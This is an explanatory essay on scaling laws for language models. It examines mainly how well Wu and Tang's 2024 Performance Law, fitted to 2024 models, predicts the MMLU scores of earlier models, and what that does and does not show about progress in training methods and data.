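# Scaling laws fitted to recent AI models that also fit earlier ones, and what they show about progress

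## Scaling laws, model years and three meanings of progress

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's performance to its size, the amount of text in its training, or the computing power used to train it. Developers mostly use scaling laws to predict how well a far more expensive model should perform, by fitting a curve to the results of small models they have trained. A researcher can also fit a law to this year's models and check its predictions against the recorded scores of models from three or four years ago. Wu and Tang (2024) did this in *Performance Law of Large Language Models* with a formula for one exam score, and the close match led them to ask whether the field was making much progress. How much such a match shows depends on the law's inputs and on which kind of progress is meant.

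### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its parameters are its adjustable numbers, and large models have many billions of them. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions.

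Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the usual estimate is C ≈ 6ND. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. The estimate omits some smaller amounts of computation that grow with the length of the passage. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

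Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over the tokens in that text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. This equivalent number of tokens is called the perplexity, and it is the same measure on another scale.

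A base model has had only pretraining, the first stage of training. Post-training then adds instruction tuning, where developers train the model on examples of requests and good responses, and reinforcement learning, where they reward successful outputs. The formula C ≈ 6ND leaves out the compute used in post-training.

### The loss law

The best-known law for pretraining loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted

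L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly these penalties shrink as N and D grow. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the constants and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, ten times as many parameters cut A/N^α by a little more than half.

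The refit corrected an error in the original work, where the fitting software had stopped too early. The published constants implied that the best use of a budget was about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the team's other methods and the model it built pointed to about 20. The original B was 410.7, a fifth of the corrected value. This is a reason for caution about reading exact meaning into the constants of a scaling law. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main practical result held up: the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget, because α and β are nearly equal.

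Hoffmann's team built Chinchilla to test the idea. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model, but was much smaller and trained on more data. The losses below are calculated for both models using the corrected constants.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

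Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss relative to Gopher's, but its larger training set lowers it by more. Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter and GPT-3 on fewer than two, which is why *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classes both as undertrained. The gap in predicted loss between Chinchilla and Gopher is small, but Hoffmann and colleagues measured a gain of more than seven percentage points on a broad exam.

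### Why test scores need a different curve

That exam was MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, and the team estimated that experts would score about 89.8%.

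Test accuracy has a floor and a ceiling, so a formula that rises without limit as compute grows cannot describe it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use an S-shaped function instead. They give each model a capability c and each test a difficulty d, and predict the score from c − d. The predicted score levels off near 0% when c is far below d and near 100% when c is far above d, and it is 50% when they are equal. (On a four-option test, the curve starts at 25% instead of 0%, and its midpoint is correspondingly higher.) They also found that capability grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so test scores follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against that logarithm. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) also uses an S-shaped function because scores are bounded.

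An S-curve is nearly straight in the middle, so a simpler log-linear law, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points, often works well for models with middling scores, but it fails at the ends of the curve. On MMLU, the GPT-3 models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, all at the level of guessing, and the one with 175 billion scored 43.9%. A straight line through the scores of the two largest models, extended down to 2.7 billion parameters, predicts about 15%, much worse than guessing.

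Test scores are also less closely tied to compute than loss is. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) lists post-training, the choice of data and the model's date among the factors that weaken the link. Hendrycks and colleagues reported an early example, UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned on question-answering data. It scored 48.9% and beat a GPT-3 model sixteen times its size. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes capability gains as coming increasingly from post-training, so leaving it out of C matters more now than it did then.

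### Running a law backwards

Suppose a researcher fits a law to recent models and finds that

score = 10 × log₁₀(C) − 170.

Under the scaling law, a model trained with 10²² operations should get 50 points, one with 10²³ should get 60, and one with 10²⁴ should get 70. For an old model trained with 10²³ operations, the backward fit compares the real score to the predicted 60 points. The residual is the real score minus the predicted one.

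If the old model also scored 60, then everything researchers learned in the intervening years added nothing at that scale, at least nothing that this test registers. Its makers would have done no better with today's methods. If it scored 50, the residual is −10, and since a recent model needs only 10²² operations to score 50, the old model's makers needed ten times the compute. That factor is the compute-equivalent gain of the newer methods. A residual of −5 would mean a factor of about 3.2, and −3 a factor of 2. (Multiplying physical compute by such savings gives what researchers call effective compute.)

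This arithmetic assumes that the old methods would also have gained 10 points from every tenfold increase in compute. If they gained only 5, an old-style model would need a hundred times the compute, not ten, to climb from 50 to 60. The size of the gain would then depend on the scale at which one measures it.

The choice of inputs matters just as much. Gopher performs worse than predicted for its compute by a law that takes only total compute and is fitted to models with Chinchilla's proportions of parameters and tokens. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the better proportions gave a two- to fourfold saving in compute for the largest models of the time. Much of Gopher's shortfall disappears under a law with separate terms for parameters and tokens, because that law already predicts worse performance from a model trained on so few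 tokens. The discovery of better proportions was real in both cases, but it counts as better method under the first law and as more data under the second.

A good backward fit would be surprising because researchers normally fit a scaling law within a single model family, where only size and data vary. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, compared more than 40 families and found that all five constants of the loss law often differ dramatically between them. Even within a family, the best achievable error in predicted loss was typically about 4%. When they borrowed the size constants from other families, they could sometimes predict a new family well, but for the 175-billion-parameter OPT model the error ranged from 15% to 37%, depending on the size of the models used for fitting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic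 System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla law's forecasts got worse as the gap in compute widened between the models used for fitting and those being predicted. A law that holds across makers, years and sizes at once has therefore passed a hard test of prediction, but it may predict well for the wrong reasons.

### Compute and date rose together

A scaling law fitted to recent models can also fit earlier ones for the wrong reason, mainly because newer models have usually been bigger. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute by itself adds 10 points, better methods add another 5 points every year, and the leading developer multiplies its compute by ten each year.

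| Year | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10²² | 40 |
| 2022 | 10²³ | 55 |
| 2023 | 10²⁴ | 70 |

An analyst who fits a law to the last two rows, with compute as the only input, will find that tenfold compute adds 15 points. The law then predicts the 2021 model's score of 40 exactly. Methods supplied a third of the gain, but the analyst would naturally conclude from this fit that they contributed nothing. An analyst who plots the same scores against the calendar will make the opposite mistake and attribute 15 points a year to the passage of time.

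Including both compute and a year term in the law does not separate their effects in data like these. Ten points for compute and five for the year fit perfectly, but so does any other pair that adds up to fifteen, including fifteen and zero or zero and fifteen. A model that breaks the pattern would show how to divide the points. For example, a small 2023 model trained with 10²² operations would score 50 in this world, while the compute-only law predicts 40.

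Real data are less extreme, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues name this overlap as a limitation of their estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to avoid it by estimating the effect of compute within single families of Meta's Llama models, where the training recipe stays the same and only the scale changes. I don't think this solves the problem, because their central estimate of the yearly saving in compute from better methods was fourfold, fivefold or twentyfold, depending on which of three Llama families they used.

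Fitting a law to models from a single year, as Wu and Tang did with ten models from 2024, has a similar advantage, since the effects of date cannot then be mistaken for the effects of scale. But if the largest models of that year also came from the developers with the best data, the estimated effect of size will still include some of the effect of good data.

The error can also run the other way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many efficiency gains attributed to the passage of time came from growing compute, because some methods improve efficiency more in larger models. Its examples are the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the later move to Chinchilla's proportions. It estimates, partly by extrapolation, that these two changes could account for most of the gains between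 2017 and 2023. A year term would make those gains look like a steady stream of discoveries, when they came largely from two discoveries whose benefits grew with compute.

### Three senses of progress

"Progress" can mean that newer models do better than older ones trained with the same compute. Chinchilla's lead over Gopher is a clear example. Comparing older models with a scaling law fitted to recent ones is a good way to detect this kind of progress, because the older models should fall below the line. The comparison works only if the older models' scores are well away from the test's floor and ceiling, and if the law's inputs don't already include the improvement.

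Progress can also mean that an ability is absent in small models and appears abruptly in larger ones. Researchers also call this jump with scale "emergence". GPT-3's sharp improvement on MMLU between 13 and 175 billion parameters looks like an example. A backward fit gives at best a hint of such a jump, and can mislead a careless analyst. Suppose a smooth law fitted to large recent models predicts 45% for a small old model that scores 25%. The shortfall could come from primitive methods or from the model's size, since a small recent model might also score 25%. Distinguishing these explanations requires small and large models from the same period.

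The most ambitious sense of progress is a new kind of ability, one that earlier methods could not have reached on any affordable budget. A backward fit cannot detect this, because it needs a test on which the old models earn informative scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Early models' scores on such a test show no trend to fit. Their scores on MMLU do, but human experts could already answer its questions.

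## The Performance Law of 2024: the formula and the question it raised

Chuhan Wu and Ruiming Tang, two researchers at Huawei, published the Performance Law in August 2024 to help companies plan large training runs. Companies want to know how good a model will be before they pay to train it, and Wu and Tang thought a forecast of its loss would help only a little. Loss is hard to compare between companies because it depends on the test text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. MMLU scores were easier to compare, and most developers reported them. The Performance Law predicts a model's MMLU score directly from a few numbers that developers choose before training. *P-Law* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Wu and Tang co-wrote, later applied a similar idea to recommendation systems.

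### The formula

Three of the inputs describe the model's shape: the number of layers, the hidden size and the feed-forward size. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers that all have the same design. Each layer updates the list in turn. The hidden size is the length of this list. Inside each layer, a feed-forward block expands the list to a greater length, called the feed-forward size, then transforms it and shrinks it back. The fourth input, T, is the amount of training text in trillions of tokens.

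Before a final correction, the formula has the form

score = w₁ log(layers) + w₂ log(hidden size) + w₃ log(feed-forward size) + w₄ log(T′) + b.

Wu and Tang fitted five numbers, the four weights and the constant b. Since every input enters through its logarithm, doubling a given input adds the same number of points however large the model is. Doubling the layers adds about 9.7 points, doubling the tokens adds about 3.7, and doubling either width adds almost nothing. With natural logarithms, this makes w₁ about 14 and w₄ about 5.3, while w₂ and w₃ are close to zero.

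Wu and Tang limit the number of training tokens the formula counts, T′, according to the model's size. They set T′ = min(T, S), where T is the number of training tokens in trillions and S is the model's size in billions of parameters, so the formula counts at most 7 trillion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters. The cap is a thousand tokens per parameter, fifty times Chinchilla's ratio. It affects only small models with very long training runs and makes no difference to the large models of 2020 to 2022.

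The final correction is an instability discount, u, which lowers the prediction most for large and deep models because their training is more likely to suffer from numerical imprecision or faulty software. A coefficient, γ, sets the strength of the discount, and Wu and Tang suggest that developers adjust it to reflect their own record and their confidence in their equipment. They also use γ to diagnose training problems. One of their own models scored so far below expectation that only a γ of about 3.7 could account for it, and they then found several bugs in the training code.

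A separate variant covers mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Their total number of parameters therefore differs from the number used per token, and the formula for ordinary ("dense") models cannot account for both.

### One prediction worked through

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 96 layers, a hidden size of 12,288 and a feed-forward size of 49,152, and was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens. The formula's cap has no effect on GPT-3, because 0.3 is far below 175. Each doubling of the number of layers adds 9.7 points, and going from one layer to 96 takes 6.58 doublings. The token term is negative, because its logarithm is zero at one trillion tokens and GPT-3 was trained on fewer.

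| Part of the formula | Points |
|---|---|
| 96 layers | 63.9 |
| 0.3 trillion tokens | −6.4 |
| Both widths, the constant and the discount, taken together | 5.2 |
| Predicted MMLU score | 62.7 |

The full formula gives 62.71, far above the 43.9 that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for GPT-3 in 2020. It is close to the 62.1 that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues measured in *GPT-Fathom* (2023) for text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model with further training.

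Gopher and Chinchilla both have 80 layers, and Chinchilla is smaller only because its layers are narrower. Under the Performance Law's weights, the narrower layers barely lower Chinchilla's predicted score, while training on 4.7 times as many tokens raises it by about 8 points, close to the gain that Hoffmann's team measured. So in this law too, the benefit of Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data appears as an effect of more data.

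### Depth as a stand-in for size

The law's weights don't match how width and depth affect a model's parameter count. In a transformer of standard proportions, according to Kaplan and colleagues, the number of parameters is about 12 × layers × (hidden size)². Doubling both widths therefore quadruples the parameter count but adds almost nothing to the predicted score, while doubling the layers only doubles the count but adds 9.7 points. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 with 350 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, all with 24 layers and 300 billion training tokens. Before the discount, the law predicts practically the same score for all three.

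The most likely explanation is that depth is a proxy for total size. Developers seldom increase depth or width alone. The GPT-3 family, for example, grows from 12 to 96 layers as it grows from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. If the ten models that Wu and Tang used follow the same pattern, their data can hardly show whether depth or width improves performance, and a fit may attribute nearly all of the improvement to one of them. Separating the effect of compute from that of date is difficult for the same reason.

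In experiments that vary a model's shape but hold its size fixed, depth matters much less than the Performance Law predicts. Kaplan and colleagues found that the losses of a model with 6 wide layers and one with 48 narrow layers differed by less than 3%. The law, before its discount, would put the two models 29 points apart on MMLU, though the comparison is rough because models that small would score near chance. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two models with 1.01 billion parameters each, excluding token embeddings, and reports that the one with 36 layers was consistently better than the one with 9.

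Adding layers can also make a model worse. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained two models of roughly 7 billion parameters and got a loss of 2.298 with 32 layers and 2.417 with 64. They attribute this to the training signal weakening as it passes back through the layers, so that the earliest layers of a very deep model learn little. They trained each design only once, which is thin evidence for a general rule. Still, their results are compatible with those of *Index SLM Technical Report*, because 9 layers may be too few at one billion parameters and 64 too many at seven billion.

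Fahim and Karim extrapolate that a model as wide as GPT-3 stops benefiting from depth at about 23 layers. In the Performance Law, going from 23 layers to 96 adds about 20 points before the discount. The two accounts of GPT-3 are therefore compatible only if the discount is very large or the layer count is a proxy for something else.

A stand-in is good enough for a backward fit as long as the old models have the usual proportions. It is much less safe for choosing the shape of a new model, which Wu and Tang also recommend. A developer who took the formula's weights literally would build an extremely deep and narrow model, and only the discount penalizes that shape.

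### Ten models fitted, 55 predicted

Wu and Tang fitted the law to ten open models from 2024, ranging from 7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and gave some of them extra weight. They then used it to predict the scores of 55 models from different developers and years. Five fitted numbers are a lot for ten data points, particularly when the researchers also choose the weighting, so the evidence for the law comes mainly from its predictions for other models rather than from how closely it matches the ten.

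The successes Wu and Tang stress include Gopher, which DeepMind presented in 2021, and PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. Both are much older than the fitted models and were trained on far less data, under a trillion tokens each. Neither model's score influenced the five fitted numbers. But both scores had been public for years when Wu and Tang chose a cap, a discount and the strength of each, and those choices can improve the fit to earlier models as effectively as a fitted weight can.

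GPT-4 is a weaker case because OpenAI has never published its shape or the size of its training set, so any prediction of its score has to rely on outside estimates. Wu and Tang also propose using the law in reverse, to guess a closed model's structure from its MMLU score. An estimate made that way couldn't be used to test the law, because it would agree with the law automatically.

The law also correctly predicted the performance of OLMoE and MiniCPM3, which came out after Wu and Tang had fitted it, so nobody could have tuned it to these models. These are the cleanest tests in the paper, but they don't show whether the law holds for earlier years. Both models date from autumn 2024, and their developers had much the same methods available as the developers of the ten models used to fit the law.

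An independent study helps show how surprising this is. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected 92 open base models released between 2019 and 2024 and tried to predict their scores on a dozen tests. The errors below are for MMLU, with five worked examples in each prompt.

| Method of prediction | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| The median score of the other models | 12.3 |
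| A log-linear formula in parameters and tokens | 8.4 |
| A flexible model using only parameters and tokens | 4.0 |
| The same with data and design features added | 3.5 |

So model size and the amount of training data, without a date, are enough to predict a model's score to within about four points on average. This supports Wu and Tang's observation that size and data explain much of the difference in performance across makers and years. The log-linear formula does much worse than the flexible one, probably because the collection includes many tiny models that score no better than guessing, and a straight line fits those poorly. Liu and colleagues also found that the features with the most influence on the predictions described either the data or the model's scale. The scale features they mention include width, which has almost no effect in the Performance Law.

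Their test is easier than a backward fit in one respect. They held out models at random, so when the flexible model predicted a model from 2020, its training data always included others from that year. It could therefore attribute the effect of old methods to small datasets, a problem Wu and Tang avoid by fitting to a single year.

### "Are we making much progress in these years?"

Wu and Tang raise this question near the end of their paper and call it tough. Models of the GPT-3 era had more than 100 billion parameters but at most a trillion training tokens, and a law fitted only to 2024 models still predicted their scores well. The question is therefore whether models now get better results from the same size and amount of data, and their evidence suggests that the improvement was small.

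They don't claim to have a full answer, but they think the main progress is that the community has accumulated much more high-quality data. They write that an ordinary developer can now easily pick out one trillion good tokens, even from public datasets, but that getting past ten trillion of the same quality is difficult because most text comes from web pages and only a small part of it is worth training on. They expect this to get harder as the supply of human-written books and papers dwindles and AI-generated text spreads over the web.

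Under the law's weights, going from GPT-3's 0.3 trillion tokens to 10 trillion adds nearly 19 points. Finding, filtering and cleaning all that text took a good deal of research and engineering. But the number of tokens is an input to the law, so this kind of progress doesn't show up in the residuals. Wu and Tang's answer is therefore consistent with their result.

Their other example is the ecosystem, meaning the shared hardware, software and experience that now make a training run less likely to go badly wrong. The law's fit to older models is harder to explain here, because if large runs in 2021 failed in ways that developers had learned to avoid by 2024, Gopher and PaLM should have scored below its predictions. Wu and Tang reply that training very large models remains a serious challenge, so the same discount suits both older and newer ones. That may be true, but the discount is the most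 flexible part of the formula, and a value that suits both periods could hide an improvement in one of its causes.

Wu and Tang write that a model may beat its prediction because its data are better, its architecture is more effective than the standard transformer, its training strategy is efficient, or it was trained on a lot of exam-like text. All but the last would count as progress in methods. Wu and Tang use these causes to explain differences between developers, but they could also explain differences between years. If methods improved between 2020 and 2024, the residuals should drift with release date, even if the average error over all 55 models is small. Test questions in the training data could also explain an unusually high residual, and Wu and Tang suggest this may have happened when a model predicted to score 60 actually scores 80.

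*Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, a later report from Tsinghua University, describes a trend among open models from February 2023 to April 2025. The number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halved about every 3.5 months, which compounds to a factor of roughly 170 over the whole period. This seems to contradict the Performance Law, but both results can be true because they treat training text differently. The Densing Law measure counts only parameters, and developers in those years were training small models on far more tokens than before. The Performance Law counts those extra tokens as scale, up to its cap. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether training a smaller model for longer is progress or only a different way to use compute.

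### A model with 125 trillion parameters

Wu and Tang use the law to predict that a model with 125 trillion parameters, about 700 times as many as GPT-3, would score 94.77 on MMLU. They close their discussion by hoping to see language models at an unprecedented scale, and to learn whether a quantitative change in computing power makes a qualitative difference to machine intelligence.

This is about five points above the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for human experts, and five points below a perfect score. Differences of that size are hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives the example of Google's Gemini Ultra, which scored 83.7% with the usual five examples in the prompt and 90.04% with a more elaborate method that included written-out reasoning. The change in prompting raised the score by more than six points,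 which is more than the gap between the hypothetical large model's score and 100%.

A more basic problem is that MMLU scores can't go above 100%. The questions come from practice exams and textbooks, and people already know the answers. A model that answered 95% of them but could do nothing else of interest would get the same score as one that also settled scientific questions nobody had been able to answer. Wu and Tang therefore couldn't tell from any score between 94.77 and 100 whether they were seeing the qualitative difference they hoped for.

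The formula has no upper limit. Without the discount, doubling the layers of the 125-trillion-parameter model once more would raise the prediction to about 104. The formula also produces a smooth curve with no sudden breaks, so it would predict 94.77 for the 125-trillion-parameter model whether or not a new ability appeared at that size.

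## How well the Performance Law fits the earlier models

Wu and Tang list a real and a predicted MMLU score for each of their 55 models. The averages and differences below are new calculations from that list. The average error, ignoring direction, is 3.8 points. In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, S-shaped curves of test scores against compute are off by about 6 points when they forecast the scores of models with ten times as much compute. The Performance Law's error is smaller, but the list includes at least some of the models used to fit it, which lowers its average.

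The average residual is only +0.1 when overestimates and underestimates are allowed to cancel. The list suggests that this is because the law overestimates old models and underestimates new ones, at least among small models, rather than because it is accurate for every year.

### Residuals by generation

Two families on the list, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, have three generations each. The first generations date from 2023 and the last from mid-2024.

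| Generation | Average residual | Model with 7–8 billion parameters | Model with 65–72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | −10.3 | −19.2 | −4.9 |
| Llama 2 | −5.4 | −12.7 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | −1.0 | +1.3 | −1.8 |
| Qwen | −0.1 | −0.6 | +5.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 | +1.2 | +0.9 | +5.1 |
| Qwen 2 | +6.4 | +7.6 | +7.2 |

In both families the average residual rises with every generation, as it would if newer models performed better at the same scale. The law has no input for the date, so a fit to 2024 models will predict the newer models closely and overestimate older ones with the same shape and amount of training text.

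The generations contain different mixes of sizes, so it is safer to compare models of similar size. Doing so shows that most of the unexplained improvement is in small models. From Llama 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose by 31.6 points, of which the law predicts 11.1 from the larger training set and leaves 20.5 unexplained. From Llama 65B to Llama 3.1 70B, the score rose by 15.9 points, and only 3.1 are unexplained. The pattern is weaker in the Qwen models, where the unexplained improvement was 8.2 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.1 at 72 billion.

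This also means the effect of size has changed. In the first Llama generation, from early 2023, the 65-billion-parameter model scored 28 points more than the 7-billion one. In Llama 3.1, from 2024, the 70-billion model scored less than 13 points more than the 8-billion one. The law predicts gaps of 14 and 16 points, which is only half the real gap for the first generation but roughly right for Llama 3.1.

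The floor of the test accounts for part of this. Llama 7B scored 35.1, only ten points above guessing, and a log-linear law tends to overestimate models in that range. But the floor doesn't explain why newer models of the same size or smaller score so far above it. The difference also appears when models' scores are compared directly, without using the law's weights. Gemma 2 2B, a Google model from 2024, scored 52.2 after training on 2 trillion tokens. Llama 2 7B scored 45.3 with the same number of tokens and more than three times as many parameters.

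### Exam problems, books and Chinchilla

Wu and Tang noticed that the first Llama models score far below the law's predictions. They think these models were trained on too little knowledge-rich text, such as exam problems, which helps more on MMLU than ordinary web pages do. They add that larger models may narrow the gap, and give Llama 65B, text-davinci-002, Gopher and PaLM as examples. They also suggest that models trained on a lot of Chinese data tend to score higher than the law predicts because their developers include more exams and exercises.

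Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta (2023) had already offered a related explanation in *LLaMA*. Their training data contained only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the developers of Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM used up to 2 terabytes of books.

Chinchilla, which is not on the list, is a good test of these explanations. It has almost the same depth, size and amount of training data as Llama 65B, and the law predicts a score of about 68 for both. Llama 65B scored 63.4. Chinchilla, which DeepMind released almost a year earlier, in 2022, scored 67.5, so Llama's shortfall can't simply be due to its date. Some of the drift across the Llama generations is probably Meta catching up with methods or data that DeepMind already had.

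Brief fine-tuning on instructions was enough to remove Llama 65B's shortfall. In a single experiment by Touvron and colleagues, it raised the model's score from 63.4 to 68.9, slightly above the law's prediction. Post-training isn't an input to the law, so a five-point gap between a model's actual and predicted scores may reflect little more than whether its developer took this extra step.

Small models from before 2023 are a much bigger problem for the law, and the list doesn't contain any. The only entries from those years are Gopher, PaLM 540B and text-davinci-002, all of them with at least 175 billion parameters. The law's predictions for some of the missing models follow from their published shapes and token counts:

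| Model | Year | Real score | Law's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | 2020 | 24.9 | 48 |
| GPT-3 13B | 2020 | 26.0 | 51 |
| PaLM 8B | 2022 | 25.4 | 53 |
| PaLM 62B | 2022 | 53.7 | 62 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 2022 | 67.5 | 68 |

The three smallest models scored no better than guessing, but the law predicts scores of around 50 for them. Some small models from 2023 scored just as badly. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 26.8 for MPT 7B and 26.2 for Falcon 7B, while the law would predict more than 50 for both. Wu and Tang's list includes the largest Falcon and PaLM models but none of the smaller versions. There may be an innocent reason for leaving them out, but the omission makes the law look much more accurate for earlier years than it is.

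### The model that stood in for GPT-3

Wu and Tang say their law works for models from 2020 to 2024, but their only evidence for 2020 is the entry for text-davinci-002. They give it GPT-3's shape and number of training tokens, so its predicted score is the same as GPT-3's, 62.7. The listed real score is 63.1, only 0.4 points higher.

But text-davinci-002 is a later model than the GPT-3 of 2020. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) use OpenAI's documentation to trace how the models are related in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*. The original GPT-3 was called davinci. In 2022 OpenAI released code-davinci-002, a descendant trained on text and billions of lines of code, which became the base of the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI then fine-tuned it on human-written demonstrations and highly rated model outputs to make text-davinci-002. An OpenAI help page confirms that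 text-davinci-002 came later, since it lists training data up to June 2021, a year after GPT-3 came out.

The original GPT-3 scored 43.9 when Hendrycks and colleagues tested it in 2020, about 19 points below the law's prediction. The law would predict 43.9 for a model with GPT-3's shape trained on only about 9 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the real number.

Zheng and colleagues tested the whole series with the same prompts, which helps to show where the improvement came from.

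| Model | What it is | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | The original GPT-3 | 34.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 with fine-tuning | 46.7 |
| code-davinci-002 | The later base model | 69.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | The later base model with fine-tuning | 62.1 |

Zheng and colleagues' score for the original GPT-3 is almost ten points lower than the one from 2020, probably because the answers were marked differently. Hendrycks and colleagues took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Zheng and colleagues let the model write freely and then looked for an answer in the text, so a model that didn't follow the format could lose marks on questions it might otherwise have got right.

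Fine-tuning helped GPT-3 a lot under these conditions, but text-davinci-001 is still 16 points below the law's prediction. The later base model scored 22 points higher than text-davinci-001, and fine-tuning lowered that base model's score, so the big improvement came from the new base model. Ye and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain how training differed between the two series, so it is unclear what changed. If the later model had one trillion training tokens instead of 0.3 trillion, the law would predict 69 for text-davinci-002, which would no longer match its actual score. If it had the same number, the methods or the data must have improved a great deal in two years. Neither possibility supports the claim that the law fits models from 2020.

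The law also fails to explain Gopher's lead over GPT-3. Gopher was trained on the same number of tokens and had 1.6 times as many parameters. It scored 60.0 on MMLU, 16 points more than GPT-3, but the law predicts that it should score two points less because it has fewer layers. Touvron and colleagues suggest that Gopher's larger supply of books may be the reason, since the two models did about equally well on other tests. If so, better-chosen data added about 16 points on MMLU within roughly eighteen months, and much less on other tests.

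The law also gets the order of some models wrong. It puts Llama 13B five points below GPT-3, but Llama 13B scored 46.9, three points above GPT-3, with about a quarter of the training compute. Du (2024) credits this result to more training tokens and better data filtering. In a more extreme case, Qwen 2 0.5B scored 45.4, also above GPT-3, with 350 times fewer parameters and about a ninth of the compute. The law predicts 41 for Qwen 2 0.5B and 63 for GPT-3.

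### What ten models can support

Wu and Tang argue that such a simple function is unlikely to overfit. They could have used more than ten models but wanted to show how well a fit to a few would generalize. However, they gave extra weight to models whose developers had checked the training data for test questions, which makes the effective sample smaller than ten. They report no margins of error for the function's fitted weights. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that fits to three to five models from one family may be inaccurate. A fit to ten models from several families is not obviously more reliable, because differences between developers add noise.

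The paper also doesn't mark which ten models it used to fit the law. More than fifteen of the models it lists are open models from 2024 in the right size range, so readers can't separate those ten from the models used to test the law, or calculate an average error for the tests alone.

Wu and Tang chose the constants in the instability discount by hand, not by regression. They did the same for the rule that counts at most a thousand tokens per parameter and for several numbers in the mixture-of-experts variant. They also recommend a separate correction that bends predictions above 90 towards 100.

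The token rule alone can change the sign of a residual. Qwen 2 0.5B was trained on 12 trillion tokens, but the rule counts only half a trillion of them. Without the rule, the law would predict 58 instead of 41, and the residual would be −12.5 instead of +4.7. The average residual for the Qwen 2 generation would fall from +6.4 to +1.3. The drift at 7 and 72 billion parameters would remain, because the rule doesn't affect those models. Comparisons between models of similar size are therefore more trustworthy than averages for whole generations.

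Some of the inputs are guesses, which Wu and Tang mark and say are probably inaccurate. These include inputs for the closed models GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini Ultra, and the number of training tokens for several others, including Mistral Large and the largest Qwen 1.5 model. If the number of tokens is off by a factor of two, the prediction changes by 3.7 points, about as much as the law's average error.

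At least one unmarked input also looks wrong. The list gives 21 layers for Qwen 1.5 4B, but 21 layers of the listed widths would hold only about 1.7 billion parameters. Around 40 layers would bring the total close to 4 billion, counting the parameters that represent the vocabulary. With 40 layers, the law would predict 60 instead of 53, and the residual would change from +2.9 to −4.2.

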